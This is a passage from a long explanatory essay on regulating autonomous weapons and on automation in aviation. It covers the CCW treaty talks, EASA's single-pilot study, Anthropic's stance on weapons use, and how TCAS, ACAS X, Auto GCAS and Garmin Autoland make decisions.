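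The drawback is that someone must already know roughly where the target is. A force under heavy jamming may not know this, yet commanders most want a weapon that can search widely when they are being jammed. Losing the radio link also ends supervision. The proposal allows for this, but the weapon must then be able to destroy or disable itself.

The ICRC (2019) points out that civilian industry already accepts similar duties. Standards for autopilots and industrial robots set strict requirements for supervision, predictable behaviour and a way to switch the machine off or make it fail safely. Unlike autopilots, however, autonomous weapons face opponents who try to deceive them.

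### Whether existing law is enough

Russia argues that the existing laws of war already govern autonomous weapons, and the United States prefers voluntary norms to a treaty. The ICRC concedes part of their case, saying that its recommendations are grounded in existing law and that a rigorous legal review should already lead a state to adopt many of them. Countries that have joined Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty, must review every new weapon, and the ICRC says a new review is needed if learning changes how a weapon selects its targets.

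Each state reviews its own weapons, and states disagree about what the law requires. One government's lawyers may accept a test record that another's would reject. A treaty would at least give states the same text to apply. The ICRC also says that clear rules would save developers costly redesigns.

The claim that existing law is enough looks weaker for weapons that target people. The ICRC finds it "difficult to envisage realistic combat situations" in which such weapons would not create a significant risk of violations, but it does not rule them out. A government could argue that a drone over a trench far from any village, with software that recognises raised hands, is lawful today, so prohibiting that drone would require a new rule.

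### Cheating, and what lasers and landmines suggest

A treaty would restrain the states that obey it, and critics fear that rival states would cheat. Cheating would probably be hard to detect, because a drone that waits for an operator's approval may be physically identical to one that does not and differ only in a single setting. Even if a government let inspectors read its code, it could install a different version the next day.

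Supporters' preferred precedent is the ban on blinding lasers. In 1995 the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty with separate protocols for particular weapons, banned lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently. The protocol has no inspectors, yet no army is known to have used such a weapon on a large scale. According to the ICRC, the ban succeeded because nobody had put the weapon into service. The ban was also easy to obey because armies had other ways to disable soldiers and kept the right to use lasers against equipment.

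Autonomous weapons fit this pattern only in part. The ICRC says that armies now use them mostly against objects, so a ban on targeting people could still come early. But when diplomats met in November, alarm was growing about the use of lethal autonomous weapons in Ukraine, Sudan and the Middle East. A drone that can find soldiers without a radio link is also obviously useful to an army, which makes it hard to give up.

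Landmines are closer to autonomous weapons in how they work, because a sensor triggers them too. States first restricted landmines in a 1980 CCW protocol, and a stronger version in 1996 added requirements for fencing and monitoring and limited how long some mines could stay active. Most governments still thought civilians were at too much risk, and in 1997 they agreed to ban mines that a person sets off, but left anti-vehicle mines legal. The ICRC's plan would similarly ban autonomous weapons that target people and limit those that target objects.

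The 1997 Mine Ban Treaty has saved many lives. The number of mine victims fell steeply after it, although the United States, Russia and China never joined. Its weakness was that governments could leave when they felt threatened. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, which all border Russia, had left by early 2026. They withdrew openly, as the treaty allowed, so better inspection would not have kept them in.

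Mines also leave better evidence than software does, because deminers can dig one up and identify it, while a drone's wreckage may not show whether a person chose its target. Outsiders could more easily check a limit built into the hardware, such as a short range or a timer that disables the weapon. Supporters can also point out that a country obeying the ICRC's rules could keep its automatic defences against drones from a country that broke the rules, at least away from towns. It would still give up an offensive weapon that its rival might have, and no current inspection method removes that risk.

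### The Geneva talks

States have discussed autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) since 2014. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. In 2023 they asked a group of government experts to draft "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". The Netherlands chaired the group and kept revising a "rolling text" of possible rules.

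Even the definition of the weapon was disputed. The December 2025 version of the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* covers systems that "identify, select, and engage" a target without intervention. *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*, a bulletin from the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will, describes "identify" as one of the most disputed words at the September 2025 session. Each verb added to a definition can narrow it. If a weapon must do all three things to be covered, a government can exempt it by saying that a person identified the target.

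Brazil told that session, on behalf of 42 countries, that the text was good enough to start negotiations. A year later, more than 70 took that view, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). The ICRC (2026) agreed but called the text incomplete. In a separate paper, the ICRC (2026) asked for a ban on targeting people and for targets to be limited to those that are military by nature. The draft lacked both of these central parts of the ICRC's plan. The experts adopted their final report on 4 September 2026.

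The CCW's Review Conference, which opened in Geneva on 16 November, had to decide what to do next. Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026) reported that Russia blocked the agenda on the first day in a dispute over observers' rights. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a binding protocol.

Counts of the countries that support binding limits vary with how support is defined. In August, Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted 130 countries that had ever expressed support for a binding instrument. Halfway through the conference, it published a count headlined *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, but the legal news service Jurist describes those 98 as supporting or open to negotiating one.

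Løvold (2026), who sympathises with the treaty's supporters, follows the drafting hour by hour in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. Early in the week, a majority backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening, all its operative parts were in square brackets, which mark disputed wording. On Friday night the majority gave up the word "protocol" and offered an "instrument" with binding and non-binding elements. Under the draft at about two in the morning, states would still "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate" and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions was gone.

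Under the draft final document, as Jurist describes it, the expert group has 2027 and 2028 to draft an instrument. States will decide only after the drafting whether it becomes a binding protocol or a non-binding framework. The Swiss chair called the deal a significant achievement. A diplomat from a country that wanted new laws called it "disappointing but could have been much worse", according to The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026). The experts' earlier task was to draft elements of an instrument, so the mandate to draft the instrument itself is progress. However, the United States and Russia, which both opposed a binding mandate, can still veto the result.

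Three days later Mirjana Spoljaric (2026), the ICRC's president, told the UN Security Council that no weapon should put the conduct of hostilities beyond human control. Some observers and former military officials now want states to consider negotiating outside the CCW, as they did for the 1997 mine ban. That would remove the veto, but the United States, Russia and Israel, which are among the countries best able to build these weapons, would probably not join the treaty.

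## The case for delegating only what can be shown to be safe

Aviation regulators, safety engineers and some AI developers would decide case by case what someone must prove before a machine may act alone, rather than forbid some machines whatever their record, as a treaty would. They may let software do one job on an aircraft but not another, and new evidence can change either decision.

### Who has to prove what

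The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) certifies civil aircraft and drafts the EU's aviation rules. In a paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific regulators in September 2026, EASA (2026) wrote that AI "cannot lower safety expectations".

A manufacturer that wants software to take over a pilot's task must show that this is safe, and the regulator does not have to show that it is dangerous. This matters most when nobody knows whether it is safe. The regulator then refuses approval, which gives the manufacturer a reason to produce the missing evidence.

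Applicants must also state the conditions in which they claim the system works, which EASA calls its operational domain, and what it should not be used for. For the drone at the ridge, the domain might be flight over recently mapped hills with both altimeters working. Good test results there would be no evidence of how it performs over the sea. Such limits protect people only if operators keep to them. In September 2026 the US Federal Aviation Administration withdrew its permission for a single pilot to fly certain Cessna Citation jets, citing safety concerns and "widespread noncompliance" with the old rules (Godlewski, 2026, *FAA Pulls Citation Single-Pilot Authorization*).

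When a part fails or conditions change, the system needs a safe fallback. A warehouse robot can stop, but an aircraft has to keep flying, so its fallback must be another pilot or controller. In a design called runtime assurance, a simple, verified monitor takes over when a complex controller is about to leave safe limits. Some weapons have no fallback that is safe for everyone. If a ship's gun holds fire whenever a target's identity is uncertain, it spares a passing airliner but may let a missile through.

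How much proof the applicant needs depends on the harm that a failure could do. A rough measure is

expected deaths per flight = chance of failure × deaths per failure

Suppose an airliner crash kills all 200 people on board, while a small drone that crashes on farmland kills one person per 1,000 crashes. The drone could then crash 200,000 times as often as the airliner for the same expected number of deaths per flight, so its maker would need far less evidence to show that it is safe enough.

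Checking a system's output can also replace some of the proof that the system is safe. EASA would let aviation companies use an AI tool without formal approval if someone fully and independently verifies its output, but not if they rely on the output unchecked. By that standard, an operator who spends twenty seconds on a target proposed by Lavender would hardly be verifying it, so the software itself would need strong evidence behind it. EASA also warns that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough, because people may trust a system too much or too little.

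### One pilot awake in cruise

EASA applied these principles to a proposal from aircraft manufacturers. EU rules require two pilots on commercial jets, and long flights carry extra pilots so the crew can rest. The manufacturers suggested letting one pilot fly alone during the cruise while the other slept, so long flights would need fewer pilots. EASA calls this extended minimum-crew operations. Under EASA's terms of reference, these operations had to be at least as safe as today's.

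Dutch and German aerospace researchers tested whether the idea could meet that demand. *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025) combines their results. The team interviewed manufacturers, surveyed European pilots and examined how having one pilot at the controls would affect events in cruise, from a routine radio call to a fuel leak. It also ran two simulator experiments, one in an Airbus A320 simulator on fatigue, boredom and sleep inertia (grogginess after waking), and one in an A350 simulator on normal flight and failures. The resting pilot was away for 150 minutes at a time, including time to wake up and take a briefing.

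One of the second pilot's jobs is to notice when the first falls ill. In a 1971 simulation, colleagues took between 30 seconds and four minutes to detect subtle incapacitation, with an average of 90 seconds. Rutten et al. found no single instrument that could detect every kind of incapacitation. Eye trackers may fail when a pilot wears sunglasses, and software that looks for illogical inputs has few inputs to check in cruise, when a healthy pilot may not touch the controls for a long time. A cabin attendant could check on the pilot every 15 minutes, but if illness is equally likely at any moment, the average wait for the next visit would be seven and a half minutes, five times the average detection time in the simulation. Many cargo flights have no cabin crew.

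Sleepiness is a more ordinary danger. In the A320 experiment, 80 per cent of the crews reported high fatigue during the single-pilot period, and several pilots thought they had briefly nodded off.

Waking the other pilot does not immediately restore a crew of two. Earlier research suggests that sleep inertia can last up to 35 minutes. Pilots in the A350 experiment found it hard to follow a rule that kept the woken pilot out of decisions for a fixed time, and thought it especially unrealistic when the sleeper was the captain. If the cabin suddenly lost pressure at 35,000 feet, the sleeper would typically have only 15 to 30 seconds to wake, understand what was happening and put on a mask before losing the ability to act usefully.

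A lone pilot also has nobody to catch mistakes. During a simulated medical emergency, one pilot chose the wrong airport to divert to, and the crew corrected the mistake only after the second pilot came back. One error cannot show how often this would happen, but cross-checking is meant to catch errors of this kind. Software could check some predictable tasks, though not every decision. The pilot at the controls would also have to stay belted in for up to two and a half hours, while healthy pilots go to the toilet about every two hours on average.

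Some results favoured the manufacturers. Pilots in the A320 experiment rated their workload as comfortable or lower, and crews handled an engine fire equally well whether or not one pilot had just been resting. But few crews took part. The rested pilot was also already awake and back in the cockpit when the fire began, so the experiment did not test the hardest case, a fire while one pilot is asleep.

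The manufacturers had said that new systems would detect illness and support the lone pilot, but they gave Rutten and colleagues no details. The researchers therefore could not estimate how well these systems would work, and did not assume that they would. They concluded that an equivalent level of safety "can currently not be demonstrated". They did not show that single-pilot cruise is dangerous or estimate how many more accidents it would cause. EASA added that the reference for this finding was today's cockpits. Only a company designing a better cockpit could have supplied the missing evidence, though it may think the choice of reference unfair.

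The choice of baseline is easier to criticise. Existing rules let one pilot nap for up to 45 minutes while the other flies alone, and many pilots in the survey said they had fallen asleep or seen a colleague do so. "Equivalent" safety means no worse than this imperfect practice, which never had to pass the same test. Longer rests might also leave pilots less tired at landing, but the researchers had too little evidence to say. The burden-of-proof rule therefore gives this possible benefit no weight, just as it gives none to unproven safeguards.

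EASA accepted the finding and paused the idea, as AIN's *EASA Pauses Research into Single-pilot Flight Operations* (2025) reported in June 2025. It turned its rule-making towards "smart cockpits", whose new systems must first be shown to bring benefits with two pilots on board. That task was also on hold by 31 October 2025, according to EASA's *European Plan for Aviation Safety (EPAS)* (2026), and no restart appears to have followed. ALPA, the US pilots' union, which has jobs as well as safety to protect, warns in *RCO Update The Fight to Keep Two Pilots on the Flight Deck* (2025) that the pressure for smaller crews continues despite the new name.

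EASA has not ruled out machines that act alone. Its draft guidance from June 2026 covers "advanced automation", in which the person may be remote or absent during the operation. But its first proposal for binding rules, from November 2025, covers only AI that assists people or works with them, and in September 2026 EASA had yet to respond to public comments on it, according to *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026).

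### Anthropic's argument from reliability

Anthropic's refusal to let customers use Claude in fully autonomous weapons rests on a similar argument. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, published on 26 February 2026, its chief executive wrote that frontier AI systems, the most capable general-purpose models, are "simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons" (Amodei, 2026). The Pentagon was threatening to drop the company in a contract dispute at the time, as Fortune reported in *Dario Amodei says he cannot in good conscience bow to Pentagon's demands* (2026).

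Amodei writes that fully autonomous weapons may prove critical to national defence, and that the partially autonomous weapons in use in Ukraine are "vital to the defense of democracy". Unlike Heyns, he does not call fully autonomous weapons wrong in themselves. He objects that an unreliable product would endanger American troops and civilians, that without proper oversight these weapons cannot match the judgement of trained soldiers, and that the guardrails they need do not yet exist. Anthropic offered to work with the Pentagon to make the systems more reliable, but by his account the Pentagon had not accepted.

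The statement gives no error rates and describes no tests, so readers have to take Anthropic's judgement that its models are not reliable enough largely on trust. It still deserves some weight, because a supplier seldom tells a willing customer that its product is not good enough for the job. The claim covers only large general-purpose models as they were in February 2026, so it needs rechecking with each new generation, and it does not apply to simpler software built for one task, such as the Phalanx gun's. Under a burden-of-proof rule, though, Anthropic would not have to prove its claim, because whoever wanted to put its models in a weapon would have to prove that they work.

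### Would airliner standards keep cheap drones out of a war?

An airliner carries passengers for decades, while an attack drone may cost a few hundred dollars and destroys itself on its first successful flight. When the enemy changes its jamming, the drone's makers may have to update the software within weeks. Civil regulators work far more slowly. EASA started work on AI rules in June 2024 and plans to deliver some of the adaptations for particular parts of aviation in 2028. An army that waited that long for each approval would field outdated software, and soldiers would die for lack of drones that worked well enough, whereas delay in approving single-pilot cruise mostly costs airlines money. Bondar and Mande's complaint about "indefinite caution" is therefore a strong one when applied to drones.

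Safety engineers can answer that the amount of proof needed depends on the possible harm, so a cheap drone need not meet an airliner's standard. European rules already treat small civil drones separately, and operators of riskier flights assess the dangers of the particular operation. An army could likewise quickly approve software that steers a drone through jamming over a battlefield, where a crash would destroy little besides the drone. It could also quickly approve software that homes in on a target an operator has picked, provided the software does not lose that target and lock on to something else.

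Choosing targets is different because the expected number of deaths does not depend on the drone's price. A 500-dollar drone that mistakes a bus for an army truck can kill everyone on the bus. The army would need strong evidence that the software chooses targets safely, but collecting it need not take years, because Ukraine uses so many drones. Target-selection software could run on drones that people still steer and record what it *would* have attacked, much as EASA wants new cockpit systems to be proven with two pilots aboard.

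This reply works well for flying and navigation, and less well for target selection. The operator's own choice may be wrong, so a record of how often the software agreed with the operator does not show how often it was right. The record may also no longer apply once the enemy adopts new disguises or the software is updated. There is also no agreed baseline. EASA could compare one pilot with two, but an army would need to know how often its own operators hit civilians by mistake, and few armies publish such figures. A country fighting for survival may reasonably accept more risk than an airline, although part of that risk falls on civilians near the front, who had no say in the decision.

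### Where the three positions part

Supporters of wider autonomy, supporters of a treaty and those who want proof first disagree on four questions:

- Are environment models good enough? Michael's case for automatic defences assumes that a machine can tell an attacking missile or drone from everything else. The ICRC doubts that sensors can settle whether a person is surrendering. Safety engineers would accept a model only for the conditions in which someone has tested it.
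- Do human supervisors catch the machine's mistakes? Bondar and Mande would leave people a veto, and the ICRC would generally require someone who can switch the weapon off. Both safeguards fail if that person notices too late or trusts the machine too much.
- Can anyone show beforehand that a system is safe? Hegseth treats barriers in testing as a risk in themselves, while the ICRC doubts that tests can make a swarm or a weapon that keeps learning predictable enough. If they cannot, demanding proof first amounts to a ban on such weapons.
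- Who sets the limits, and who answers for the harm? US officials rely on national policy and the commander, and the ICRC wants a treaty. Civil aviation has a regulator that neither builds nor flies the aircraft and can withdraw its permission. Armed forces generally approve their own weapons, and Anthropic's refusal raises the further question of whether a supplier may set limits of its own.

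## Decisions computed from hand-written models: avoiding collisions and the ground

Since the 1990s, airline pilots have received automatic instructions to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. Some fighters can now pull out of dives automatically, and some small aircraft can land with nobody at the controls. Engineers wrote the rules and models behind these systems largely by hand, and each system performs a narrow task.

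### TCAS and the last minute before a collision

Airliners normally stay apart because planners assign them different altitudes and air traffic controllers direct them. The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) is a backup for when these measures fail. The United States made it compulsory on large aircraft after collisions over San Diego in 1978 and Cerritos, California, in 1986.

*Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) sets out the rules TCAS follows. TCAS sends radio queries to the transponders of nearby aircraft. They reply with their altitude, and TCAS works out their distance from the time the reply takes. It then extends the flight paths of its own aircraft and the other one in straight lines. If the two would soon pass too close, TCAS compares a standard climb with a standard descent, assuming that the pilot reacts after five seconds.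 It picks the direction that leaves the bigger gap, and then the gentlest manoeuvre that leaves enough room. The pilot hears an instruction such as "Climb, climb" and flies the manoeuvre.

Earlier simulations cited by Katz and colleagues suggest that TCAS cuts the risk of a collision about 8-fold if one aircraft has it, and about 62-fold if both have it and both crews obey. But crews do not always obey. Over Überlingen in Germany in 2002, TCAS told one crew to climb and the other to descend, but the first crew followed a controller's instruction to descend, and the aircraft collided. According to *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012), reversing TCAS's instruction to the other crew would have prevented the collision, but the system's rules did not allow this. Pilots' procedures now give TCAS priority over the controller,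 so the software largely decides which way the aircraft goes, although a person still moves the controls.

TCAS also alerts too often. In US data, more than 80 per cent of its alerts came during normal operations, for example when a small aircraft passed 500 feet below an airliner as both pilots intended. Engineers struggled to fix this because changing one rule can alter collision risk and alert rates in ways that are hard to predict. According to *Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System* (Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson, 2013), the last major revision took nearly six years and made only a few changes.

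### A cost table computed before take-off

In 2009 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began formal research on a successor, the Airborne Collision Avoidance System X (ACAS X). Its engineers describe how aircraft move and assign a penalty to each bad outcome, and a computer works out the best response to every situation, so the engineers do not write rules for when to alert. The method is the Markov decision process described earlier for the drone at the ridge.

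In the version for airliners, five variables make up the state:

- the difference in altitude between the two aircraft;
- the airliner's own vertical speed;
- the other aircraft's vertical speed;
- the previous advisory, meaning the last instruction given to the pilot;
- the time left until the aircraft are too close horizontally.

The last variable greatly reduces the computation. Because this version never issues turn instructions, a single countdown can replace both aircraft's horizontal positions, headings and speeds. ACAS Xu, a version for unmanned aircraft, can also instruct turns. It needs seven variables to choose among four turns and no action, according to *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (2026).

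The actions are 16 possible advisories plus "clear of conflict", according to *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (2021). The transition probabilities describe what might happen in the next second. The other aircraft accelerates at random, with small changes more likely than large ones and no preference for up or down. The pilot's response delay is also random, with the same chance of a response in each second. An earlier design assumed that every pilot responded in the same predictable way. Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer, in *Collision Avoidance System Optimization with Probabilistic Pilot Response Models*, warned that safety could suffer if real pilots responded differently.

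A near-collision carries a large cost. Issuing an advisory, strengthening it or reversing it each carries a small one. The computer then fills in a table using the Bellman equation, named after the mathematician Richard Bellman:

Qₖ(s, a) = c(s, a) + Σ p(s′ | s, a) × minₐ′ Qₖ₋₁(s′, a′), summed over all next states s′

Qₖ(s, a) is the lowest expected total cost after taking action a in state s with k seconds left. Its formula is the same as the earlier one for Vₖ(s), except that it keeps a separate total for each action instead of only the lowest.

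The calculation, called dynamic programming, runs backwards in time. With no time left, the cost is high if the two aircraft are at nearly the same altitude and zero if they are not. The computer then steps back one second. For each combination of altitude and vertical speeds, it applies the equation to every advisory, using the costs it has just found. It stores the totals and steps back another second.

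The table may need as many as 10 million states. The possible trajectories through them outnumber the particles in the universe, but the computer doesn't have to list them because each step of the calculation uses only the results of the previous step. Kochenderfer and colleagues computed the table in about ten minutes on an ordinary desktop computer, and it took up about 300 megabytes.

### The lookup in flight

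The aircraft carries the finished table, so it has little left to compute in the air. Once a second, ACAS X updates its state estimate, which it stores as a set of possible states with a weight b(s) for each. It looks up the cost of every advisory in each of those states, interpolating where a state falls between two entries, and averages them:

expected cost of a = Σ b(s) × Q(s, a), summed over the possible states s

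It then chooses the option with the lowest average, which may be to issue no advisory. TCAS, by contrast, uses a single best guess about the other aircraft.

A known flaw of this shortcut is that the software never chooses a manoeuvre to give the sensors a better view, because each entry in the table is calculated as if the state will be known exactly from the next second on. That probably matters little here, since new readings arrive every second whatever the pilot does.

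If both aircraft carry such a system, they coordinate by radio. The one with the lower transponder address chooses first and sends "do not climb" or "do not descend" to the other. The other aircraft's software then adds a large penalty to the forbidden advisories.

### When an alert is worth its cost

Suppose a collision costs 1, an alert costs 0.005, and an alert cuts the risk of collision tenfold.

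| Risk without an alert | Expected cost of silence | Expected cost of an alert | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.010 | 0.005 + 0.001 = 0.006 | Alert |
| 0.4% | 0.0040 | 0.005 + 0.0004 = 0.0054 | Stay silent |

The break-even point is a risk of about 0.56 per cent. Below it, the system gives no alert even when one could reduce the danger, because pilots who hear too many needless alerts stop trusting them. If the designers doubled the penalty for an alert to 0.01, the break-even point would rise to 1.1 per cent and the system would give no alert in either case.

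The table covers only a single moment. The real calculation also counts what the system could do later, which can make waiting the best choice. Suppose the other aircraft is at nearly the same altitude and the risk is 0.8 per cent. One second from now, the readings will show, with equal probability, either that it is drifting clear, with no risk left, or that the risk is 1.6 per cent. Alerting now carries a penalty of 0.005 + 0.0008 = 0.0058. The penalty for waiting is zero if the aircraft drifts clear and 0.005 + 0.0016 = 0.0066 if it does not, which averages 0.0033, so the system should wait.

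That holds only while a later alert still works. If waiting a second meant that the alert only halved the risk, the average penalty for waiting would be 0.0065, and the system should alert at once.

Kochenderfer and colleagues found such a delay when they plotted the best actions for a simplified version of the problem. It surprised many people who had worked on TCAS for years, because TCAS has no such rule. Nobody had written one for ACAS X either; the delay followed from the probabilities and penalties.

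### How ACAS X compares with TCAS

Researchers at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, which developed ACAS X, compared it with TCAS by running both through the same encounters. To measure safety, they built a statistical model of US air traffic from nine months of radar recordings, generated millions of encounters from it, and counted near-collisions, in which two aircraft pass within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. To compare alerts, they replayed more than 100,000 real encounters in which TCAS had alerted a crew.

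| | Kochenderfer and colleagues | Holland and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Near-collisions with TCAS, as a share of those with no system | 9.0% | 3.6% |
| Near-collisions with ACAS X, as a share of those with no system | 4.8% | 1.5% |
| Alerts from ACAS X compared with TCAS | 40% fewer | 50% fewer |

The TCAS figure differs between the two papers, so only figures within the same column can be compared. Holland and colleagues report a 59 per cent fall in alerts in their summary but a 50 per cent fall in their results. They also found 28 per cent fewer alerts that order a climb or a descent, which disrupt a flight most.

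ACAS X is safer than TCAS and issues fewer alerts, which is impressive because a system can easily become safer by alerting more often. But both systems' advisories also cause some near-collisions. For every 1,000 near-collisions that would happen with no system, about 15 happen with ACAS X, and about 8 of those are new ones caused by its advisories. With TCAS, 36 happen, and about 16 of those are new.

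The researchers also tested their own design with simulated pilots, and spent 15 months tuning it on the same kinds of encounters they used to score it. This probably inflates the results somewhat, but it seems unlikely to explain a gap this large.

The early ACAS X did worse than TCAS in one situation, issuing 38 per cent more advisories when aircraft approached parallel runways side by side. The designers had left these approaches out of their model because such approaches are risky only if someone makes a mistake. Aircraft in the model accelerate at random, so it could not represent the fact that both crews intend to fly straight ahead. The team later built a separate table for such approaches.

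The developers flew 279 scripted encounters, and nine months of airline-style operations showed that the traffic warnings and tracking software also needed changes. RTCA, the US body that writes standards for such systems, accepted ACAS X in September 2018, according to *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018). The rules still require TCAS, and both systems will be in use for years. Some researchers have since compressed the table into a neural network, which is harder to verify.

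The accident record fits the simulations. Between 1970 and 2025, the rate of mid-air collisions involving jet airliners fell nearly a hundredfold, to about one in 650 million flight hours, although better radar and air traffic control also contributed. The rate is 160 times higher among small private aircraft in the United States, which mostly lack collision-avoidance systems and rely more on pilots looking out of the window.

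In January 2025 an airliner and an Army helicopter collided over Washington. Katz and colleagues write that TCAS performed as intended. It is designed not to give climb or descend instructions when an aircraft is very close to the ground, and the two aircraft collided at about 300 feet. Noëth (2026) reported in *US lawmakers reach agreement on mandatory ADS-B In following fatal Washington collision* that in November 2026 US lawmakers agreed in principle to require aircraft that broadcast their position to also carry equipment that receives other aircraft's broadcasts.

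### Taking the controls from a fighter pilot

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), in service on US Air Force F-16s since 2014, flies the escape manoeuvre itself because a pilot who blacks out in a hard turn cannot follow an advisory. Flying an undamaged aircraft into the ground accounts for 75 per cent of F-16 pilot deaths, according to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, an account by one of the system's developers.

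The system uses the aircraft's position and performance, together with a digital map of the terrain, to continuously predict the path the jet would follow if it rolled its wings level and pulled up at 5 g, five times the force of gravity. The pilot can keep diving as long as that path clears the ground. Just before it no longer would, the software takes over and flies the manoeuvre.

A jet diving at 45 degrees and 200 metres per second loses about 140 metres of height every second. If it takes one second to roll level and loses another 300 metres while pulling up, the software can wait until the jet is about 440 metres above the ground before acting. One second later, the jet would be about 140 metres too low to recover.

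Auto GCAS waits this long because fighter pilots dive and fly low on purpose. Intervening earlier would disrupt attacks and training, and give pilots good reason to switch it off. Its late intervention resembles runtime assurance, with a human pilot in place of the complex controller. The pilot is on the loop because they can override the system, but is out of the loop when unconscious.

According to the U.S. Air Force, the system performed 1,670 automatic pull-ups over 103 flights without a failure in tests that ended in 2010. If the test dives were like real ones, this is good evidence that the system fails less often than about once in 550 attempts.

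Lockheed Martin credits the automatic ground collision avoidance system with saving 13 pilots and 12 aircraft. Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives 12 pilots and 11 aircraft, probably because it is slightly older. In one case, a foreign student pilot training with the Arizona Air National Guard lost consciousness during a manoeuvre. The system rolled his F-16 upright, and he regained consciousness and pulled up harder. He later visited the squadron that had tested the system. That squadron had lost one of its pilots and a photographer in a similar crash in 2001, in a jet without the system. According to the U.S. Air Force, the squadron's commander said that an automatic pull-up could have saved them.

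Both counts come from organisations that helped to develop Auto GCAS, and neither includes crashes that it failed to prevent. Counting a save also requires judging that the pilot would not have recovered alone. That judgement is fairly safe when the pilot was unconscious in a dive. The laboratory's estimate that the system can prevent 98 per cent of such F-16 deaths is harder to check.

The automatic ground collision avoidance system was extended to the F-35 in 2019, and the Air Force was still expanding and upgrading it in May 2026, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* (2026). Its good record does not justify automatic control in general, because software that takes the controls on a false reading can cause a crash, as it did on the Boeing 737 MAX.

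### An emergency landing with two conscious pilots

Garmin's Autoland, first certified in May 2020, can take over flying an aircraft for the rest of a flight. A pilot or passenger can start it with a button, and it also starts by itself if the pilot does nothing for a certain time or the cabin loses pressure. It picks an airport by weather, terrain and runway, among other things, and announces its plans by radio. It then lowers the flaps and landing gear, lands, brakes and shuts down the engines. ABC News' *Small plane lands itself safely with Autoland system* (2025) reported that it does not work if the aircraft has mechanical problems or runs out of fuel.

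Autoland was first used in a real emergency on 20 December 2025. A twin-engine King Air with two pilots and no passengers was climbing through 23,000 feet after leaving Aspen, Colorado, when the cabin suddenly lost pressure. The pilots put on oxygen masks, and Autoland engaged automatically. It chose an airport near Denver and landed there safely, as AIN's *King Air B200 Lands Safely after Garmin Emergency Autoland Activation* (2025) reports.

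Autoland broadcast "pilot incapacitation" over the radio, but both pilots were conscious. Their company says they chose to leave the system on because they were in cloud and ice over mountains and did not know why the cabin had lost pressure. It also cites the system's "binary (all-or-nothing)" design, which did not let them hand over only part of the flying. The pilots monitored the system and were ready to take over. Meanwhile, the tower controller believed the crew could not answer and stopped other traffic.

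Autoland reacts to cabin pressure and to a lack of pilot input. Neither directly shows whether someone on board can fly the aircraft, and in this case they wrongly indicated that no one could. The mistake did no serious harm, because landing at the nearest suitable airport was a sensible plan anyway, but it made the pilots' role less clear. AvBrief's *So Who's Really in Charge Here?* calls them "passengers by choice" and reports that the system at one point interfered when they tried to take part.

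By October 2026 more than 2,500 aircraft had Autoland, but this was still its only recorded use in an emergency (Daleo, 2026, *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland*). A single success is weak evidence of reliability, since a system that failed half the time would pass its first trial half the time. The main reason to trust Autoland is the testing done for its certification. In September the FAA and EASA approved it for another aircraft, the single-engine PC-12 Pro (Daleo, 2026, *Emergency Autoland Certified for PC-12 Pro*).

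EASA's approval of Autoland is consistent with its refusal to allow single-pilot cruise. If nobody on board can fly, the aircraft will usually crash without Autoland, so even an imperfect system saves lives. Single-pilot cruise, by contrast, would take a healthy second pilot off duty.

### Which of these conditions targeting lacks

An airliner's collision avoidance system uses five variables, all of which instruments can measure or estimate. Auto GCAS needs the jet's own motion and a terrain map. Software that selects targets may have to determine whether a man is surrendering or whether a hotel houses troops, and no instrument measures either. Aircraft also help each other avoid collisions by reporting their altitude and agreeing which will climb, whereas an enemy hides and sends false signals, and civilians on the ground carry no transponders.

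The designers of ACAS X had months of radar recordings from across a continent, which showed whether two aircraft had come too close. Systems that avoid the ground deal with terrain that stays the same. Armies have a great deal of drone video, but often nobody finds out who was in a truck that a drone destroyed, so the recordings can't be labelled with the right answer. The enemy's vehicles and disguises also change during a war.

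The clearest difference between avoiding a collision and deciding to shoot is the goal. Nobody in either aircraft wants a collision, so regulators, manufacturers and pilots' unions only had to agree on how many needless alerts to accept. ACAS X can act on a small risk because a mistaken alert usually leads only to a brief climb or descent, whereas a mistaken shot may kill someone. Suppose that shooting an innocent person is judged to be as bad as letting an attacker through. Software that minimised expected harm would then fire only if the chance of an attack were above 50 per cent. If shooting the innocent person were judged ten times worse, the threshold would be 91 per cent. No committee has agreed on how much worse it is, and the laws of war do not specify a ratio.

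Missile defence at sea is only partly like collision avoidance. Tracking and aiming are similar, because radar measures an incoming object's distance, speed and course, and its path follows from physics. Identifying the object is a different problem. The crew of the USS *Vincennes*, for example, misidentified the Iranian airliner and shot it down.

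## Decisions learned in simulation: air combat and drone racing

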